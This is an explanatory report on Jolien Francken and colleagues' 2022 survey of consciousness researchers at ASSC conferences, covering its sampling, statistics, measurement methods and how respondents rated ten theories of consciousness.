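# Jolien Francken's 2022 survey of consciousness scientists: design and main findings

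## Who was asked, and how the survey was run

In 2018 and 2019, seven researchers, most of them at the University of Amsterdam, polled people at the annual conference of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness (ASSC). They asked what respondents take consciousness to be, how they would measure it, which theories they find promising and which beings they think have it. Francken, Beerendonk and colleagues (2022) reported the answers of 166 respondents in *An academic survey on theoretical foundations, common assumptions and the current state*. In the best-known result, 67.1% of respondents thought machines definitely or probably could have consciousness.

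### The subject and its vocabulary

Consciousness science studies subjective experience with the methods of neuroscience and psychology, and philosophers play a large part in it. In a typical experiment, a researcher shows an image so faintly or briefly that the subject sees it on some trials and misses it on others, then compares the brain activity in the two cases. Researchers hope to find the neural correlate of consciousness (NCC), the brain processes that accompany conscious but not unconscious processing. Brain imaging can also help doctors look for residual consciousness in brain-damaged patients who cannot communicate.

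The philosopher Ned Block distinguished two meanings of the word "consciousness". Phenomenal consciousness is what it is like for a subject to have an experience, such as how a ripe tomato looks to the person looking at it. Access consciousness is the availability of a mental content to reasoning, report and other cognitive processing, which lets the same person say that the tomato is red or pick it out from the green ones. Researchers disagree about whether there can be experience without access. The disagreement matters for experiments that rely on what people report, because they measure access directly, and phenomenal consciousness only to the extent that the two coincide.

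The philosopher David Chalmers named the hard problem of phenomenal consciousness. The problem is to explain why there is any experience at all, even once science has explained every function and behaviour. Chalmers calls explaining how a brain tells colours apart or produces a verbal report an "easy" problem, however long it takes to solve.

### Why the authors asked

Francken and colleagues thought researchers broadly agreed that subjective experience is the thing to explain. Problems arise when researchers operationalise it, or turn it into something an experiment can measure. One research group may count a stimulus as conscious when the subject reports having seen it, another when the subject can tell it from an alternative more often than expected by chance. Both groups publish their results as work on consciousness, but if the two procedures pick out different things, the findings do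 not build on each other and pooling them in a meta-analysis makes little sense.

Francken and her coauthors doubt that brain data can settle which definition of consciousness is right. An experimenter has to adopt some conception of consciousness before choosing what to manipulate and record, so the data bear on the question only within that conception. On this view, the disagreement comes before the experiments, and a reasonable first step is to find out what people in the field assume. Francken also gave a talk at the 2018 conference on why the search for the neural correlates of consciousness (NCC) was misdirected.

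Francken, who has posts in psychology at Amsterdam and in philosophy at Radboud University in Nijmegen, designed the survey with Johannes Fahrenfort, Anil Seth and Simon van Gaal. She and Lola Beerendonk collected the data and analysed it with Dylan Molenaar and van Gaal. Francken wrote the draft, and Beerendonk, Fahrenfort, Seth, van Gaal and Julian Kiverstein revised it.

The authors belonged to the community they surveyed. The ASSC's programme for its 22nd annual meeting (2018) lists Seth and van Gaal as board members. *Neuroscience of Consciousness*, which published the results, has been the association's official journal since 2015, according to the ASSC's *About Us* page. Their standing presumably helped them get people's attention at the conference. It also means that the questions reflect what insiders thought worth asking.

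### From 307 responses to 166

The survey ran from June 2018 to August 2019. At the conference in Krakow, from 26 to 29 June 2018, people could answer on paper or online through SurveyMonkey. For the next conference, in London, Ontario, from 25 to 28 June 2019, the survey was online only. The authors advertised it on social media, on flyers and on slides in conference talks. They wanted to reach attendees, but other people could respond too. Respondents gave their consent first and answered anonymously.

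The survey had 22 main questions on definitions, theories, methods and the likely outcomes of research, plus a handful on the respondent's background. To keep it short, Francken and colleagues left out some questions they would have liked to ask, including whether respondents were physicalists or dualists about the mind.

The introduction restricted the main questions to the content of consciousness, "what one is conscious of, when one is conscious", as opposed to its level, which differs between being awake and being in a coma. Francken and her colleagues could not check whether respondents kept to this restriction. It suits a question about faint images better than one about whether an octopus or a machine has consciousness, where the issue is whether it is conscious of anything at all.

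The authors received 307 responses and cut them down as follows.

| Reason for exclusion | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| None (all responses) | 0 | 307 |
| Did not attend the ASSC conference in 2018 or 2019 | 99 | 208 |
| Had already filled in the survey | 13 | 195 |
| Did not confirm that they study consciousness | 29 | 166 |

All of this is self-reported. The question about earlier participation appeared only on the form used from June 2019, so it could not be used to identify anyone who answered twice in 2018, once on paper and once online, though there is no sign that many did. Respondents counted as consciousness researchers based on a single question, "Do you study or research consciousness?", so the group could include new doctoral students as well as professors who had published extensively on the subject.

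Of the 166 who remained, 76% came from the 2018 meeting and 24% from the 2019 meeting. Francken and colleagues put these groups at about 37% and 16% of each year's attendees, which implies that roughly 340 and 250 people attended. The 2018 ASSC meeting, which supplied most of the sample, included a two-hour plenary symposium on consciousness and artificial intelligence on its second day. The data cannot show whether the symposium affected anyone's answers.

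About 39% of the respondents were graduate students, 19% were postdoctoral researchers and 28% were faculty; senior faculty made up 12.7% of all respondents. Most worked in neuroscience, psychology or philosophy, with philosophers making up 22.3%, and nearly half selected more than one field. Few were computer scientists, and most knew far more about brains than about computers, which matters when interpreting the survey's figure on machine consciousness.

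The large share of students may matter less than it seems. Francken and colleagues compared junior respondents (students and research assistants) with senior ones (postdocs and faculty) and generally found no association between career stage and answers, although a comparison within 166 people would miss small differences. Still, some respondents had not finished a doctorate, which makes it awkward to call them all experts. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues, 2024) does so when it cites the survey as finding that 33.9% of "experts" think philosophical zombies, creatures physically like humans but without experience, are possible.

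### Scales, rankings and the 75% rule

Most questions offered five answers, scored from 1 for "definitely yes" to 5 for "definitely not", so a lower mean indicates stronger agreement. The authors also report the percentage who answered "definitely yes" or "probably yes", which this report calls the yes share. The yes share is easier to understand than the mean, but it doesn't distinguish firm conviction from a mild leaning.

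The mean and the yes share together still don't show how widely answers varied. The question about machines had a mean of 2.29 and a yes share of 67.1%. The question about whether something about consciousness would be left out once all functional and behavioural properties were explained had the same mean and a yes share of 67.5%. But respondents disagreed more on this second question, where the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread around the mean, was 1.21, compared with 0.94 for machines.

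On three questions about methods, respondents ranked the three options they preferred or had used most. The authors counted how often each option appeared in the top three and how often it came first. These counts are not percentages of the sample and can't be compared directly with the shares of respondents who answered yes to other questions.

The authors report consensus on a question only if more than 75% of answers fall on the yes side or more than 75% on the no side. Neutral answers count towards neither, so a question on which many people have no opinion can hardly reach the threshold. The rule is demanding enough that a two-thirds majority fails it, and only one of the eleven general questions about consciousness passed. Another team might have chosen 60% or 80% and described the same field as more united or less so. The authors have put the data online, so readers can apply a different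 threshold.

### How far the sample can carry conclusions

Francken and colleagues call their respondents a "self-selected convenience sample", meaning people who were easy to reach and chose to answer. They say they have not established whether the sample represents consciousness researchers in general.

About 63% of those who attended the ASSC conference in Krakow, and 84% of those who attended the one in London, are not in the final sample. The respondents' mix of career stages resembled the usual mix at ASSC meetings, based on information from the association. This is somewhat reassuring, but we can't tell from it whether people with settled opinions were more willing than others to fill in a questionnaire about them.

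Francken and colleagues describe the ASSC meeting as the main or largest interdisciplinary conference of consciousness science. The Science of Consciousness, a rival series that began in Tucson, Arizona, in 1994, met in Interlaken, Switzerland, from 25 to 28 June 2019, the same days as the ASSC meeting in Ontario. Its programme book, Collegium Helveticum's *The Science of Consciousness 2019* (2019), describes that series as the largest and longest-running of its kind. The book lists sessions on quantum biology, plant cognition, religious experience and panpsychism, the view that consciousness is a basic and widespread feature of nature.

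The two audiences differ for historical reasons. In *20 Years of ASSC* (2017), the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau recounts how a group broke away from the Tucson meetings because it wanted a more conventional academic conference, led by mainstream neurobiology and psychology. Lau says that many people attend both and that the two coexist amicably, but he had several times heard ASSC attendees dismiss a talk by saying it should have been at Tucson. A poll in Interlaken would very likely have produced more favorable ratings for quantum theories of consciousness, and perhaps different answers on the hard problem.

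Francken and her colleagues could partly check whether conference attendees answered differently from other researchers. Besides the 166 attendees, 66 people who study consciousness but had attended neither conference also responded. The team calculated each group's mean answer to each of 54 rating-scale questions, then correlated the means between groups. The correlation was 0.96 between the 2018 and 2019 attendees, and 0.93 and 0.92 between non-attendees and the two groups of attendees, where 1 would be a perfect linear match.

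These high correlations show that the items which drew strong agreement from attendees mostly drew it from non-attendees too, but correlations this high are easier to get than they may seem. Half of the 54 items come from two lists, one of seventeen mental functions that might run unconsciously and one of ten theories, and others ask about creatures ranging from other people to worms. Nearly anyone would rate other people as likelier to be conscious than worms, and such easy contrasts raise a correlation whatever people think about the contested items. A correlation also doesn't reflect a uniform shift, so it would be 1 even if non-attendees had scored exactly half a point higher than attendees on every question.

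The non-attendees were also volunteers, who had come across a survey aimed mainly at conference attendees. The two groups gave similar average answers, but because both were self-selected, this is not evidence that either group is representative.

An earlier poll gives some reason to think attendance can matter. For *An Informal Internet Survey on the Current State of Consciousness Science*, Michel, Fleming and colleagues (2018) recruited 249 people through social media in early 2018 and asked, among other things, which theory seemed most promising. Global workspace theory, on which a content becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, came first overall with about 28%. Non-experts favoured integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with the integrated causal structure of a physical system. The difference held when Michel and colleagues defined an expert as someone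 who had been to at least one ASSC meeting. But their non-experts included people who do not work on consciousness, whereas the 66 non-attendees in Francken's survey all said that they did, so the two findings do not directly conflict.

It may help to put a number on the uncertainty, and then to see what the number misses. For a yes share of 67% among 166 people, the usual 95% margin of error is

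1.96 × √(0.67 × 0.33 / 166) ≈ 0.07,

or about 7 percentage points either way, a range from 60% to 74%. The formula assumes that someone drew the 166 at random from the population of interest. Nobody did.

If 67% of the Krakow respondents answered yes to a question, and they were 37% of everyone there, the true share at the conference could be anywhere from 25%, if none of the other attendees would have said yes, to 88%, if all of them would have. Both extremes are very unlikely, but the formula cannot exclude a figure well outside 60% to 74%. More volunteers would narrow the margin of error without making the volunteers more typical. The margin also depends on everyone having understood the question in the same way, which is a strong assumption in a survey about consciousness.

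## How respondents defined consciousness and would measure it

Differences in how people interpret questions matter most for questions about what consciousness is. Francken and colleagues did not define phenomenal or access consciousness in the survey, because researchers in the field commonly use both terms. They also did not ask respondents for their own definitions, which they thought many people would find difficult to write and which would have been hard to analyse. Instead, they asked five questions on points where researchers' conceptions of consciousness differ. None of the five met the 75% threshold for consensus.

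### Five questions about what counts as conscious

A small majority of respondents (60.6%) thought that there is phenomenal content beyond what we can cognitively access. For example, someone absorbed in a book may notice the hum of a refrigerator only when it stops. If she was experiencing the hum all along, her experience included something she was not thinking about and could not have mentioned at the time.

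A laboratory experiment in psychology raises the same puzzle. People who see a grid of twelve letters for a fraction of a second tend to say that they saw all of them, but can name only about four. They may have experienced all twelve letters and had access to only four, or they may have experienced four letters and a vague impression of the others, and had access to all of that.

On a more indirect question, labelled "driving", 67.3% answered yes. A stock example in this debate is a person who drives home lost in thought, stops at the red lights and remembers nothing of the trip. That person may or may not have experienced the road. Francken and colleagues treat the question as another way of asking about experience beyond access. The two questions had similar totals, but the answers correlated at only 0.21, so a respondent's answer to one poorly predicts their answer to the other.

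The dispute is now about whether this is the right question. In *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness*, Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025) argue that phenomenal and access consciousness are two necessary conditions for consciousness rather than types of it. Information must have a format that could feel like something and be available, at least a little, to influence other processes. On this view, the brain might process the hum in great detail without the reader experiencing it. Someone who accepts this view would presumably answer no to the survey's question while taking phenomenal experience as seriously as anyone who answered yes.

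According to higher-order theories, a driver who sees a red light is conscious of it only if her mind also represents her as seeing it. This representation doesn't have to be a deliberate thought such as "I am looking at a red light". Only 34.5% of respondents thought that consciousness requires such higher-order states, and the mean response of 3.20 was close to the neutral midpoint of 3.

The question on response bias is easiest to explain with two people watching for a faint light in the dark. One says "yes" at the slightest hint of it, and the other only when sure. Their answers differ, but their experiences may not. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate how well someone tells light from darkness, called sensitivity or d′, from how readily they say "yes":

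d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate).

The hit rate is the share of "yes" answers when the light is there, and the false alarm rate is the share when it isn't. The function z converts each share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A cautious observer with 50% hits and 2.3% false alarms has a d′ of 0 − (−2) = 2. A bolder one with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has a d′ of 1 − (−1) = 2. The two observers are equally good at detecting the light, though the bolder one says "yes" much more often.

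Only 24.2% of respondents regarded response bias as part of conscious experience. Francken and colleagues write in their discussion that respondents agreed on separating the two. This reasonably describes the majority view, but that view did not meet the study's own criterion for consensus.

The last of the five questions asked whether unconscious processing becomes conscious at a sharp boundary or through a continuous transition. For example, a road sign in fog might become visible all at once or gradually. Respondents could choose only "sharp boundary", "neutral" or "continuous transition". Most chose a continuous transition, while 33.5% chose a sharp boundary.

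Career stage also seemed to matter here, which was rare in the survey. Senior researchers leaned more towards a sharp boundary than junior ones did (p = 0.009). However, Francken and colleagues made the same comparison across the main questions, and they mention correcting for multiple tests only for their correlations. Even if career stage made no difference to any of the 54 rating-scale items, the chance of getting at least one p-value this small would be nearly 40%, assuming the items were independent.

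The published percentages for this question are also puzzling. A sharp boundary was chosen by 32.6% of senior respondents and 22.8% of junior ones, yet by 33.5% of the whole sample. The paper does not explain this. Answers from people in neither group probably don't account for it, because the neutral answers don't add up either. The published means and standard deviations fit a scoring of 1, 3 and 5 for the three options, which implies that about 15% of the whole sample answered "neutral", compared with 22% of senior and 17% of junior respondents. Postdocs and faculty made up about 47% of the sample and graduate students 39%, so at those rates their neutral answers alone would come to about 17% of the whole sample, more than the implied 15%. Perhaps the group figures were calculated from a different set of responses. Whatever the reason, the difference between senior and junior researchers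 is weak evidence.

### How to tell whether someone saw something

Respondents then ranked up to three ways of measuring whether a subject has consciously perceived a stimulus. Most often they chose the simplest, asking subjects whether they saw it, which 97 respondents put in their top three and 48 ranked first. 71 included the perceptual awareness scale, on which subjects rate how clearly they saw something, 52 included descriptions of what the experience was like, and 43 included subjects' confidence that their response was correct.

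All four are subjective measures, which rely on what people say about their own experience. Subjective measures received 263 rankings overall, compared with 151 for objective ones. Forced-choice detection, in which the subject must say whether a stimulus was there and guess if necessary, got 38 rankings. Forced-choice discrimination, in which the subject must pick between alternatives, got 31. Neural measures got 24, and physiological ones, such as pupil size, got 20.

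Respondents clearly favored one measure of consciousness, but this is weaker than the apparent agreement about how best to measure it that Francken and colleagues describe. At least 69 of the 166 respondents did not put that measure in their top three, either because they preferred others or because they skipped the question.

One reason for preferring subjective measures is that people can perform a task correctly without consciously experiencing the stimulus. People with blindsight, a condition caused by damage to the visual cortex, can respond correctly to things they say they do not see. If correct guessing counted as consciousness, they would be conscious of those things. Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025) note in *Consciousness science* that critics dispute this interpretation of blindsight. A patient who says "no" when asked whether they saw something may have had a faint experience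 but a high standard for saying "yes".

The same worry applies to ordinary subjects. Most respondents did not think response bias was part of experience, but the measure they liked best reflects both. In the example of the faint light, counting "yes" answers would make the bolder observer look more conscious of the light than the cautious one. Francken and colleagues point out that researchers have long argued that objective measures are less vulnerable to this problem.

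### Tasks and brain signals

Respondents also ranked the tasks they had used most often to manipulate conscious perception. Each task can make a subject miss something that reaches the eyes.

| Task | How it works | Top-three rankings | First places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward masking | A second image follows the first so quickly that the subject may not see the first | 50 | 18 |
| Stimuli at threshold | The stimulus is so faint or brief that the subject sees it only on some trials | 47 | 23 |
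| Attentional blink | In a rapid stream of images, the subject misses a target that comes soon after another | 28 | 8 |
| Continuous flash suppression | Changing patterns shown to one eye hide a picture shown to the other | 27 | 16 |
| Binocular rivalry | Each eye gets a different picture, and the subject sees them in alternation | 20 | 4 |
| Inattentional blindness | A subject busy with one task fails to notice something in plain view | 16 | 9 |
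| Change blindness | The subject fails to notice a change in a scene | 12 | 1 |

Another 45 respondents had never used any of these tasks, which is not surprising in a sample that included philosophers and new graduate students.

The tasks also interfere with perception in different ways. A mask cuts short the processing of an image. In the attentional blink, the image is strong enough to be seen, but the subject's attention is still on the previous target. A brain signal that distinguishes seen from missed stimuli in one task may not do so in another. Francken and colleagues say that, across all combinations of tasks and analysis methods, the proposed signatures of consciousness cover large parts of the brain.

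Respondents most often chose measures of neural integration or complexity (46 rankings) as the brain signals most likely to indicate conscious processing of something seen. These measures capture how much brain regions interact while still doing different things. Late evoked potentials, which are voltage changes recorded at the scalp about 300 milliseconds or more after a stimulus, received 43 rankings. Long-range synchrony, in which activity in distant regions rises and falls together, also received 43. Forty-two people answered "don't know".

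Francken and colleagues conclude that respondents clearly preferred three signals, and that most expect the mechanisms of consciousness to involve late, extensive processing in several brain regions. But five signals were almost level in first-place rankings. Late evoked potentials had 16, integration or complexity 15, and long-range synchrony 14. Early evoked potentials and activity in the prefrontal cortex also had 14 each, although each was ranked only 23 times in total.

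The list has not become much shorter since. In 2025, Cleeremans and colleagues still described a "myriad" of candidate signatures. They named one that has fallen out of favour, brain rhythms of about 40 cycles per second, which were once thought to be uniquely associated with consciousness.

### Separating an experience from the report of it

When a subject reports seeing a face on some trials but not others, the difference in brain activity between those trials includes more than her experience of the face. She may have been paying closer attention beforehand, which is a prerequisite of seeing it. The consequences of seeing it include recognising the face, remembering it and preparing to press a button. The "true" neural correlate of consciousness (NCC) is the activity that remains after removing these prerequisites and consequences.

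Most respondents thought this separation was possible conceptually (78.7%), possible in experiments (66.3%) and necessary for progress (64.6%). The first figure is above the 75% threshold for consensus, but the paper describes all three results as a positive stance without a consensus.

Francken and her colleagues see a tension in these answers, because respondents preferred subjective reports as a measure but many also wanted to remove the effects of reporting. If all 166 respondents answered the question about progress, about 107 of them said that removing these effects was necessary. In that case, at least 38 of the 97 who ranked "seen or not seen" reports in their top three also thought so.

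A masking experiment by Cohen, Dembski and colleagues (2024), in *Neural signatures of visual awareness independent of postperceptual processing*, shows how much difference reporting can make. They recorded electrical activity at the scalp while 25 people looked at faces shown for about 8 milliseconds. A mask followed 17, 33, 50, 67 or 83 milliseconds after the face first appeared. In one half of the experiment, subjects pressed a button to say whether they had seen a face. In the other half, they ignored the faces and pressed a button when a green ring appeared in the same place.

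Subjects who had to report the faces said they saw 1% of them at the shortest delay, then 4%, 58%, 89% and 95% as the delay grew. A late evoked potential called the P3b, measured 300 to 500 milliseconds after the face, rose steeply over the same middle range of delays. *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness* (Del Cul and colleagues, 2007) had reported the same pattern in an earlier masking experiment and concluded that this kind of late signal was the one most tightly linked to subjective perception. But when Cohen and colleagues' subjects were only watching for rings, the faces produced no detectable P3b at any delay, even though nearly all the faces should have been visible at the longest delays. The P3b is apparently related to reporting the face, or to the mental work that goes into a report.

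One objection is that subjects watching for rings might have seen the faces less well. Chen, Cheng and Hsieh (2022) tested this in *P3b Does Not Reflect Perceived Contrasts* and found that experience was somewhat degraded when people did not have to report. In a second experiment, though, this sort of degradation did not affect the size of the P3b, so it does not explain why the signal disappears.

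Cohen and colleagues did find a signal that followed the 1%-to-95% pattern when subjects did not report. It occurred about 250 to 290 milliseconds after the face, over the front and centre of the head. This finding is less certain than the missing P3b. The signal did not follow the pattern when subjects reported, perhaps because the P3b masked it, and the researchers had to assume that subjects saw the faces equally often in both halves. Subjects with little to do may also silently name or remember the faces, so removing the button press does not necessarily isolate the experience.

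These results count against some of the late evoked potentials that respondents favoured, but they don't rule out a role for the front of the brain. Mudrik and colleagues reviewed experiments in which participants don't report what they see. They say that activity in the prefrontal cortex usually shrinks considerably without reports, but that most studies still link some parts of the prefrontal cortex to conscious vision.

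The experiment also suggests that the tension Francken and colleagues describe is manageable. Cohen and colleagues used subjective reports to establish which faces people could see, then looked for the matching brain activity when nobody was reporting. A respondent could consistently think that reports are the best evidence of what someone experienced and that people should not report while their brain activity is being recorded.

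Subjects could only answer "seen" or "not seen", so the jump from 4% to 58% to 89% doesn't establish a sharp boundary between unconscious and conscious processing. The percentages could rise just as steeply if faces became gradually clearer and each subject pressed "seen" once they were clear enough. To tell a sharp boundary from a gradual change, researchers need subjects to rate how clear each face was, as on the perceptual awareness scale.

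### What the mind can do unconsciously

Francken and colleagues also asked which of 17 perceptual and cognitive functions can happen unconsciously. For nine of them, at least 75% of respondents said yes. Motor responses received the highest share of yes answers, and the nine also included processing emotions, processing the meaning of words, detecting errors or conflicts, and holding back a response.

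Respondents were divided over whether more complex functions can happen unconsciously. For working memory, which keeps information in mind for a short time, 47.9% said yes. The figure was 33.8% for metacognition, or judging one's own mental states, and 31.9% for thinking. Francken and colleagues' comment that respondents generally assume "virtually all cognitive functions" can happen unconsciously is therefore too strong for metacognition and thinking. They also say there is little evidence for unconscious forms of either.

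The answers also depend on how researchers measure consciousness. If a subject says she didn't see a word, but the word still makes her quicker to recognise a related one, a researcher who relies on her report will conclude that she processed its meaning unconsciously. A researcher who relies on forced choices will first test whether she can guess above chance whether a word was there, and if she can, won't call the processing unconscious. Studies of working memory face a further problem, because a subject who correctly points to where an "unseen" target was several seconds earlier may have stored the location unconsciously, or may have made a conscious guess straight away and remembered the guess.

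Francken and colleagues recommend that researchers state in every study what they mean by consciousness, as some already do when they write about "conscious access" or "phenomenal consciousness". Readers could then see which findings can sensibly be pooled, and some disputes might turn out to be partly about words. The paper's example is the argument over whether consciousness resides in the front or the back of the brain, in which the two sides may mean different things by consciousness.

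## How respondents rated ten theories

Francken and colleagues asked respondents how promising they found each of ten theories of consciousness: global workspace theory, higher-order theories, integrated information theory (IIT), recurrent processing theory, predictive processing and five less prominent ones. Supporters of the first two tend to look for the basis of consciousness in the front of the brain, while supporters of IIT and recurrent processing theory tend to look in the back.

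### What the main theories claim

*Unpacking the complexities of consciousness*, by Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, presents all five theories in the words of their defenders. The paper grew out of a public debate at the 2022 ASSC meeting.

According to global workspace theory, the brain has many specialised processors, such as those for faces, words and sounds, which each work unconsciously. Information becomes conscious when a network of neurons with long-range connections amplifies it and broadcasts it to the other processors, so that the person can name it, remember it or act on it. Proponents call the sudden jump in brain activity when this happens "ignition".

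According to higher-order theories, a perception is conscious only if the mind also represents it in a higher-order state. An unconscious perception can still guide behaviour, as in the example of the driver and the red light. In some versions, the higher-order state only tracks how reliable the perception is, while in others it carries everything the person experiences.

Recurrent processing theory began with findings about the timing of vision. For about the first 100 milliseconds after an image appears, signals sweep from lower to higher visual areas, which detect shapes, colours and motion. According to the theory, this sweep produces no conscious experience. Experience arises when higher areas send signals back to lower ones, and it doesn't require attention, report or the front of the brain.

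Proponents of IIT begin with experience rather than the brain. They list properties they think every experience has, such as being unified and being specific, and ask what a physical system must be like to have them. They conclude that an experience is identical to a structure of causes and effects within the system, regardless of what the system computes. They use a quantity called Φ (phi) to measure how much consciousness there is.

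In predictive processing, the brain constantly guesses what is causing the signals it receives and uses its errors to improve the guess. A person's experience is the brain's current best guess. Anil Seth, who wrote this part of the debate paper and co-authored the survey, says predictive processing is not yet a theory of consciousness in the usual sense, because it doesn't specify the conditions under which a process is conscious.

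### The ratings

| Theory | Mean (1 = definitely promising) | Standard deviation | Yes share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive processing | 2.32 | 1.04 | 61.3% |
| Global workspace | 2.54 | 1.05 | 58.0% |
| Higher-order | 2.57 | 1.07 | 53.8% |
| Recurrent processing | 2.76 | 0.91 | 39.2% |
| IIT | 2.80 | 1.15 | 44.9% |
| Sensorimotor | 2.95 | 0.98 | 33.6% |
| Attended intermediate-level representation | 3.05 | 0.69 | 15.0% |
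| Multiple drafts | 3.14 | 0.83 | 16.8% |
| Microconsciousness | 3.32 | 0.86 | 14.4% |
| Quantum theories | 3.67 | 1.07 | 14.3% |

Predictive processing led global workspace theory by 3.3 percentage points, or about five respondents. No theory came near the 75% threshold for consensus.

Recurrent processing theory has a slightly better mean than IIT but a lower yes share. Answers like these from 100 imaginary respondents would come very close to the published figures for both:

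| | Definitely yes | Probably yes | Neutral | Probably not | Definitely not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent processing | 8 | 31 | 41 | 17 | 3 |
| IIT | 12 | 33 | 28 | 17 | 10 |

In this example, IIT has more supporters (45 against 39) but also more people who reject it outright. Unlike the mean, the yes share counts a neutral answer the same as a firm "no". IIT had the largest standard deviation of the ten theories, so respondents disagreed about it the most.

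Sensorimotor theorists explain seeing as a skill, a practical grasp of how sensations change as we move. Obscurity probably lowered the ratings of the next three theories in the table. According to one of them, the attended intermediate-level theory, consciousness arises when attention acts on representations midway through sensory processing. Its mean, standard deviation and share of yes answers imply that roughly two-thirds of respondents answered "neutral". Respondents had no "don't know" option here, so those who answered "neutral" must include people who had never heard of the theory.

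Quantum theories, which look for the source of consciousness in quantum physics, had about the same share of yes answers as these obscure theories, but respondents had evidently heard of them, since 53.9% called them not promising.

### What "promising" meant

Francken and colleagues did not define "promising". They suggest that some respondents may have taken it to mean that a theory could explain a lot in future, and others that it already does. They also write that no single theory has the endorsement of most respondents, although three theories each got a "promising" rating from most respondents. This makes sense only if someone can find a theory promising without endorsing it. Their claim about endorsement is plausible, but the ratings can't establish it because the survey didn't ask about endorsement.

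Most respondents (60.8%) rated between three and nine theories promising, while 13.9% chose two and only 10.2% chose one. Another 13.9% found none promising, and fewer than 1% chose all ten. Adding up the yes shares gives an average of about 3.5 promising theories per respondent.

The answers on higher-order theories suggest that many respondents were rating theories on their future potential. Of all respondents, 53.8% found higher-order theories promising, but only 34.5% thought that consciousness requires higher-order states. So at least 19% of respondents, or more than a third of those who found these theories promising, did not endorse their central claim.

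Francken and colleagues also attribute predictive processing's first place to its future potential. When the survey ran, most versions of it were not primarily theories of consciousness. Researchers had tested it less than its older rivals, so it had had fewer chances to fall short. *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference* (2024) is a later attempt to extract a theory of consciousness from active inference. Active inference is a development of predictive processing in which the brain also acts to make its predictions come true.

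Another possible reason is that predictive processing competes less directly with the other theories. Stephen Fleming, who defended higher-order theories in the 2022 debate, has built a higher-order model that uses predictive processing. In his model, the brain predicts what is in front of the person, and a further layer estimates whether the resulting perceptions reflect the world or noise. Someone who likes this model can rate both theories promising without contradiction.

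### Which theories appealed to the same people

Francken and colleagues used a network analysis to see how the ratings of different theories were related. Each theory is a node, and an edge between two nodes shows how closely their ratings are related when the ratings of the other eight theories are held constant.

Holding the others constant matters because two theories can look related only through a third. If r is the correlation between two sets of ratings, the correlation between theories A and B with a single other theory C held constant is

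(r_AB − r_AC × r_BC) / √((1 − r_AC²)(1 − r_BC²)).

Suppose the ratings of A and B correlate at 0.36, and each correlates at 0.6 with the ratings of C. The numerator is then 0.36 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0, so A and B have no connection beyond their shared connection with C. The analysis makes this adjustment for all the other theories at once. It also shrinks the edges and removes very weak ones, which might be due to chance.

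The theories formed three clusters, with stronger edges inside each cluster than between clusters:

- global workspace, higher-order and attended intermediate-level theories
- predictive processing, sensorimotor and multiple drafts theories
- IIT, recurrent processing, microconsciousness and quantum theories

A second technique, principal component analysis, produced the same groups. The strongest edge, 0.47, joined higher-order and global workspace theories.

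Francken and colleagues suggest that theories in a cluster may have more in common than their proponents admit. This is reasonable for the strongest pair, because Stanislas Dehaene, who defended global workspace theory in the debate, treats a system's ability to represent itself as a second dimension of consciousness, alongside global broadcasting. But the two theories still conflict, because Fleming holds that the brain can broadcast a perception widely without the person being conscious of it.

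The cluster containing IIT and quantum theories is better explained by the theories appealing to the same people than by their having similar content. Few respondents liked quantum theories, so the link between these and other theories may largely reflect how firmly people rejected quantum theories. A sample of 166 is also fairly small for estimating the 45 possible links among ten theories.

### Theories and definitions

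Francken and colleagues also correlated the ratings of the five main theories with answers to three general questions. A positive correlation means that people who found a theory more promising were more likely to say yes.

| Theory | Experience beyond access | Consciousness requires higher-order states | Something left out after functions and behaviour are explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive processing | 0.049 | 0.186* | −0.127 |
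| Global workspace | −0.246* | 0.183* | −0.120 |
| Higher-order | −0.243* | 0.502* | −0.119 |
| Recurrent processing | 0.174 | −0.051 | 0.075 |
| IIT | 0.297* | −0.214* | 0.218* |

An asterisk marks a correlation that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

The largest correlation, 0.502, is the least surprising, because the question is about the main claim of higher-order theories. It mostly confirms that respondents recognised the theory and answered with some care. The correlations for IIT are more informative but weak. The rating of IIT accounts for roughly 9% (0.297 squared) of the variation in ranked answers about experience beyond access, and about 5% for the explanatory gap question.

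Francken and colleagues go further than these numbers allow when they write that people who favour higher-order theories generally do not believe in experience beyond access. About 60.6% of all respondents did believe in it. If the correlation of −0.243 also held between saying yes to the theory and saying yes to the question, the share saying yes to both would be

0.538 × 0.606 − 0.243 × √(0.538 × 0.462 × 0.606 × 0.394) ≈ 0.27,

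which is half of the 53.8% who found higher-order theories promising. They would be less likely than other respondents to believe in experience beyond access, but about evenly split on it. Francken and colleagues also group predictive processing with the theories whose supporters have less time for phenomenal consciousness, though its correlation with that question is close to zero.

The correlations don't show whether people choose a theory that fits their idea of consciousness or adjust the idea to fit the theory. The theories may also be meant to explain different things. *Illuminating consciousness*, a 2026 review, describes IIT as aimed at the hard problem and global workspace theory as aimed mainly at access. But Dehaene thinks his own theory, global workspace, also explains what a person experiences at a given moment. Victor Lamme, who developed recurrent processing theory, said in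 the debate that the choice between the theories becomes "almost a matter of taste", depending on which criterion for consciousness someone adopts.

### Asking for one theory instead of ten ratings

Global workspace theory received 28% in the internet survey by Michel and colleagues, less than half the share of respondents who said yes to it in Francken's survey at the ASSC a few months later. The two results are compatible because Michel's respondents had to choose one theory, while Francken's could approve several. A theory that everyone ranked second would get 0% in Michel's survey but could get 100% in Francken's.

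The list of options also differed, as Michel and colleagues named only global workspace, higher-order, integrated information and local recurrence theories and grouped the rest under "other". Predictive processing, which came first in Francken's survey, wasn't named. They argue that leaving theories out probably did not change the order of the four they named. That would be true if supporters of the missing theories had divided evenly among the four, but there is no way to check.

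IIT led among non-experts with support from about 22% of them. Michel and colleagues suspect that this lead came from enthusiastic coverage in popular media, or that IIT's mathematics impresses people. They did not test either explanation, and two members of the group, Fleming and Hakwan Lau, are leading proponents of higher-order theories. All of Francken's respondents said they studied consciousness, and 44.9% of them found IIT promising, which suggests that its appeal wasn't limited to outsiders.

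### Testing global workspace theory and IIT

Researchers have rarely tested these theories against each other. Cleeremans and colleagues cite a review of experiments on theories of consciousness, in which only 15% ended up challenging a theory and 7% tested more than one.

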